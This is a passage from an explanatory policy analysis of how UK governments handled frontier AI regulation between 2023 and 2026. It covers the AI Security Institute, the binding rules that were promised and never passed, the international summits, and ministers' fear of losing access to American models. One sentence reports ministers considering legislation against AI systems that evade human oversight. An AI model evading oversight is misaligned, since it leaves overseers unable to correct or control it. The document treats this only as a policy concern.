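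Those criteria concern the model itself, and they are closer to the Centre's description than the committee's proposed bill was. The committee also wanted guidance on when developers, as well as the companies using their models, are liable for harm. Worried by reports that the AI Safety Institute could not get access to unreleased models, it asked the government to name any developer that had refused access. But it had other sources for this interest in developers. The government had already said it would legislate on the most capable general-purpose models if voluntary measures failed.

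The committee still expected regulators to do most of the work of governing AI, but thought they had too little money. The government had announced £10 million to help them deal with AI. The committee calculated that if the 14 regulators that ministers had asked to publish plans shared this equally, each would get the equivalent of about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. It called for more funding and suggested that ministers consider a levy on the industry. It also wanted the next government to complete the gap analysis, publish the results and introduce any legislation needed to close the gaps.

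In the final report, the Cambridge evidence and the Whittlestone and Moulange evidence appear only in the list of submissions. The committee did quote a 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance that Belfield and Avin wrote with 17 others. It used the paper's description of computing power as the "engine" of AI to introduce an argument for giving researchers and start-ups more access to computing power.

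## What has UK policy since done on the points it raised?

Conservative and Labour ministers have both said that the companies making the most powerful AI models would need binding rules, but by December 2026 Britain still had none. The government did more on the Centre's other point, Britain's influence on AI regulation abroad, beginning with the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### Study first, legislate later

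Ministers were treating foundation models as a separate subject before the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report. The committee recorded that in April 2023 the government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on these models, to be spent on infrastructure and public services. By June, the taskforce also had a mandate to research AI safety. In July, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, told MPs that the government could probably "do lots of this without legislation". He thought the first steps were to get access to the models and evaluate their safety.

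ChatGPT's release is a more likely cause of the new interest in foundation models than one written submission. ChatGPT had been public for less than five months when the government announced the taskforce, and the committee credited the chatbot with having "sparked a global conversation".

The government replied to the interim report on 16 November 2023. It had already left an AI bill out of that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government said it did not want to rush to legislate before it understood what AI could do, what the risks were and which kinds of rules might work. It expected to learn this from the taskforce, the Bletchley summit and its work with the leading companies. *AI Governance Update*, by the law firm Bristows, adds that the government was setting up the central monitoring of AI risks that it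 had promised in the white paper.

On 6 February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation, the government came closer to addressing the problem raised in the Cambridge evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology devoted part of the response to possible "new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose AI systems". The government said it was making the case for future "targeted, binding requirements" on these developers. According to Computer Weekly, it also thought voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models.

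This was a real change from July 2022, when ministers proposed to judge AI almost entirely by its uses. But the possible duties covered only the most capable models, a narrower group than the Centre had described.

The government again declined to legislate at once. It said it would legislate if existing measures were no longer adequate and it had found targeted ways to reduce the risks. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* quotes these conditions and compares them to putting things off until tomorrow. The comparison is a little unfair, since a hasty law might have regulated the wrong thing. But ministers would themselves decide whether the conditions had been met, and they had already said that voluntary measures would probably not be enough.

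### The institute that tests the models

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its staff test models before and after release, in voluntary collaboration with the developers. By October 2025 they had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a parliamentary answer by the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025). The institute's work fits the centre's description better than anything else the government has done, because it examines the underlying model as well as what people later do with it.

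In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The ministerial statement (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2025) said the new name better matched the work staff were already doing on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It said their work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which the department handled elsewhere.

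This leaves a gap because the bias in the invented example of the three firms is not the kind of security risk the institute looks for. Finding that bias would still fall mostly to the regulators of the separate products.

Even when the institute finds a danger within its remit, it cannot order a company to do anything. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

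### What happened to the AI bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the promise in its first King's Speech. In its reply to the committee's final report, which UK Parliament dates to 10 January 2025, it agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI. It said it would soon consult on one, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to FIN's *Government responds on governance of AI* (2025).

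The bill would have been short. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites press reports that it would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the testing institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. On 3 February 2025, the government was still promising binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems", in a document that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces. These requirements would have applied to companies because of the models they made, regardless of how customers used them.

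No such law followed, and ministers returned to the older argument that AI should be regulated according to its use. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) answered in *AI Security Institute* that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use", by expert regulators. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave much the same answer in April 2026 about the "vast majority" of systems. Even if both answers are true, they leave the original question open, because the promised law was about a handful of companies and not about most AI.

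The government did act on some uses of AI. In May 2026, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, cited existing regulation and new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. These powers may protect chatbot users, but they are not the general duties on model developers that ministers had promised.

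Pressure for more grew that autumn. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) listed problems with existing protections, including uncertain legal liability and difficulty finding what had caused a harm. Both problems arise in the example of the three firms. On 23 September, Narayan, by then AI minister, told Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

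On 12 October, ministers said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that they would consider strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight. The bill is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Ministers also said they would look at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Developers had no legal duty to follow that advice.

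Within days, the government had tabled a stronger measure. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the measure, a new clause in the cyber bill, would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. The power would formally cover the American companies behind the two examples in the Cambridge evidence, but Britain could find it hard to enforce an order against a company with few staff or assets in the country.

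The clause had not given the institute a legal right of access by the time the business committee agreed its report on 10 November. The committee found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including the lack of powers to demand access to a model or stop its deployment and the lack of a duty to report incidents. It recommended targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. General laws such as data protection apply to developers but do not fill those gaps.

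### Why ministers held back

On 6 December 2026, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026). His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. He also said that much of the AI race was between the United States and China, and that rules were of little use if there was nobody to regulate. Officials feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

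This argument is serious for a country that imports most of its advanced AI. A company that dislikes a British rule can delay releasing its model in Britain or not release it there at all, and hospitals and cyber defenders would then have to do without it. The institute's testers would also lose their best source of information. Companies can withdraw voluntary help more freely than help the law requires, but a British law might not apply to a model that its developer had never offered in Britain.

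Still, Reynolds's argument does not show that companies would leave over a modest duty, such as reporting serious incidents. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in Britain. Having no AI law also does not guarantee access to advanced models. According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), the US government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for over two weeks. Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused the withdrawal.

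### Bletchley and the summits that followed

The Centre's evidence described the UK's international role as a bridge, and ministers had their own plans for that role. The March 2023 white paper included a central function for making British rules work alongside those of other countries. In June, after a visit to the United States, Sunak announced a summit where governments, companies and researchers would agree ways to evaluate the most significant risks from AI.

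Asked whether the summit might lead to an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, he told MPs that such a body was a long way off and that talking to "like-minded countries" was a sensible first step. The summit went beyond that group and included China. Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said in the committee's *Bletchley Park AI Summit* that the event "underlines the UK's convening power". He also reminded ministers that existential risk was only one of his committee's twelve challenges.

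The Bletchley Declaration recognised potential dangers from advanced AI but created no binding rules, so it could attract countries that would never have agreed on a law. Getting governments to accept each other's tests or standards is harder than getting them to acknowledge a danger.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the voluntary commitments from companies that Labour later promised to build on in its bill. Countries with different laws could also draw on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence that came out of the Bletchley summit. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), sent the final version to MPs on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris.

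At the Paris AI summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration that China and dozens of other countries had accepted. The government said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Those may have been good reasons, but refusing to sign aligned Britain with one of the systems it might have hoped to connect.

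### Between Brussels and Washington

Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) attributes the delay in British regulation to hesitation between the European Union's binding rules and the lighter American approach. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to foreign companies operating in the EU, so a British firm that sells AI there may have to follow European rules whatever Parliament decides.

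American policy has since become harder to describe as light-touch. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Labour peer Baroness Alexander cited a new US executive order as evidence that regulation across sectors was coming. She said the order compelled developers to submit new frontier models for review. Lawfare, however, describes the framework as voluntary on paper but similar to a licensing system in practice. A British government following the American example would no longer have a clear case for leaving developers alone.

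Britain works closely with the US. The Cabinet Office said in October that the institute was testing the latest models after work with leading developers and the US government. This cooperation gives Britain knowledge it can share with countries whose testers have less access. It also gives ministers a reason to avoid rules that American companies might dislike, so their wish for influence abroad now discourages them from imposing the duties on developers that they once promised.

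An international agreement might ease that conflict, because a company could not escape a common rule by avoiding Britain. The business committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Reynolds's claim that no country could pass a frontier AI law alone is a reason to seek such a convention.
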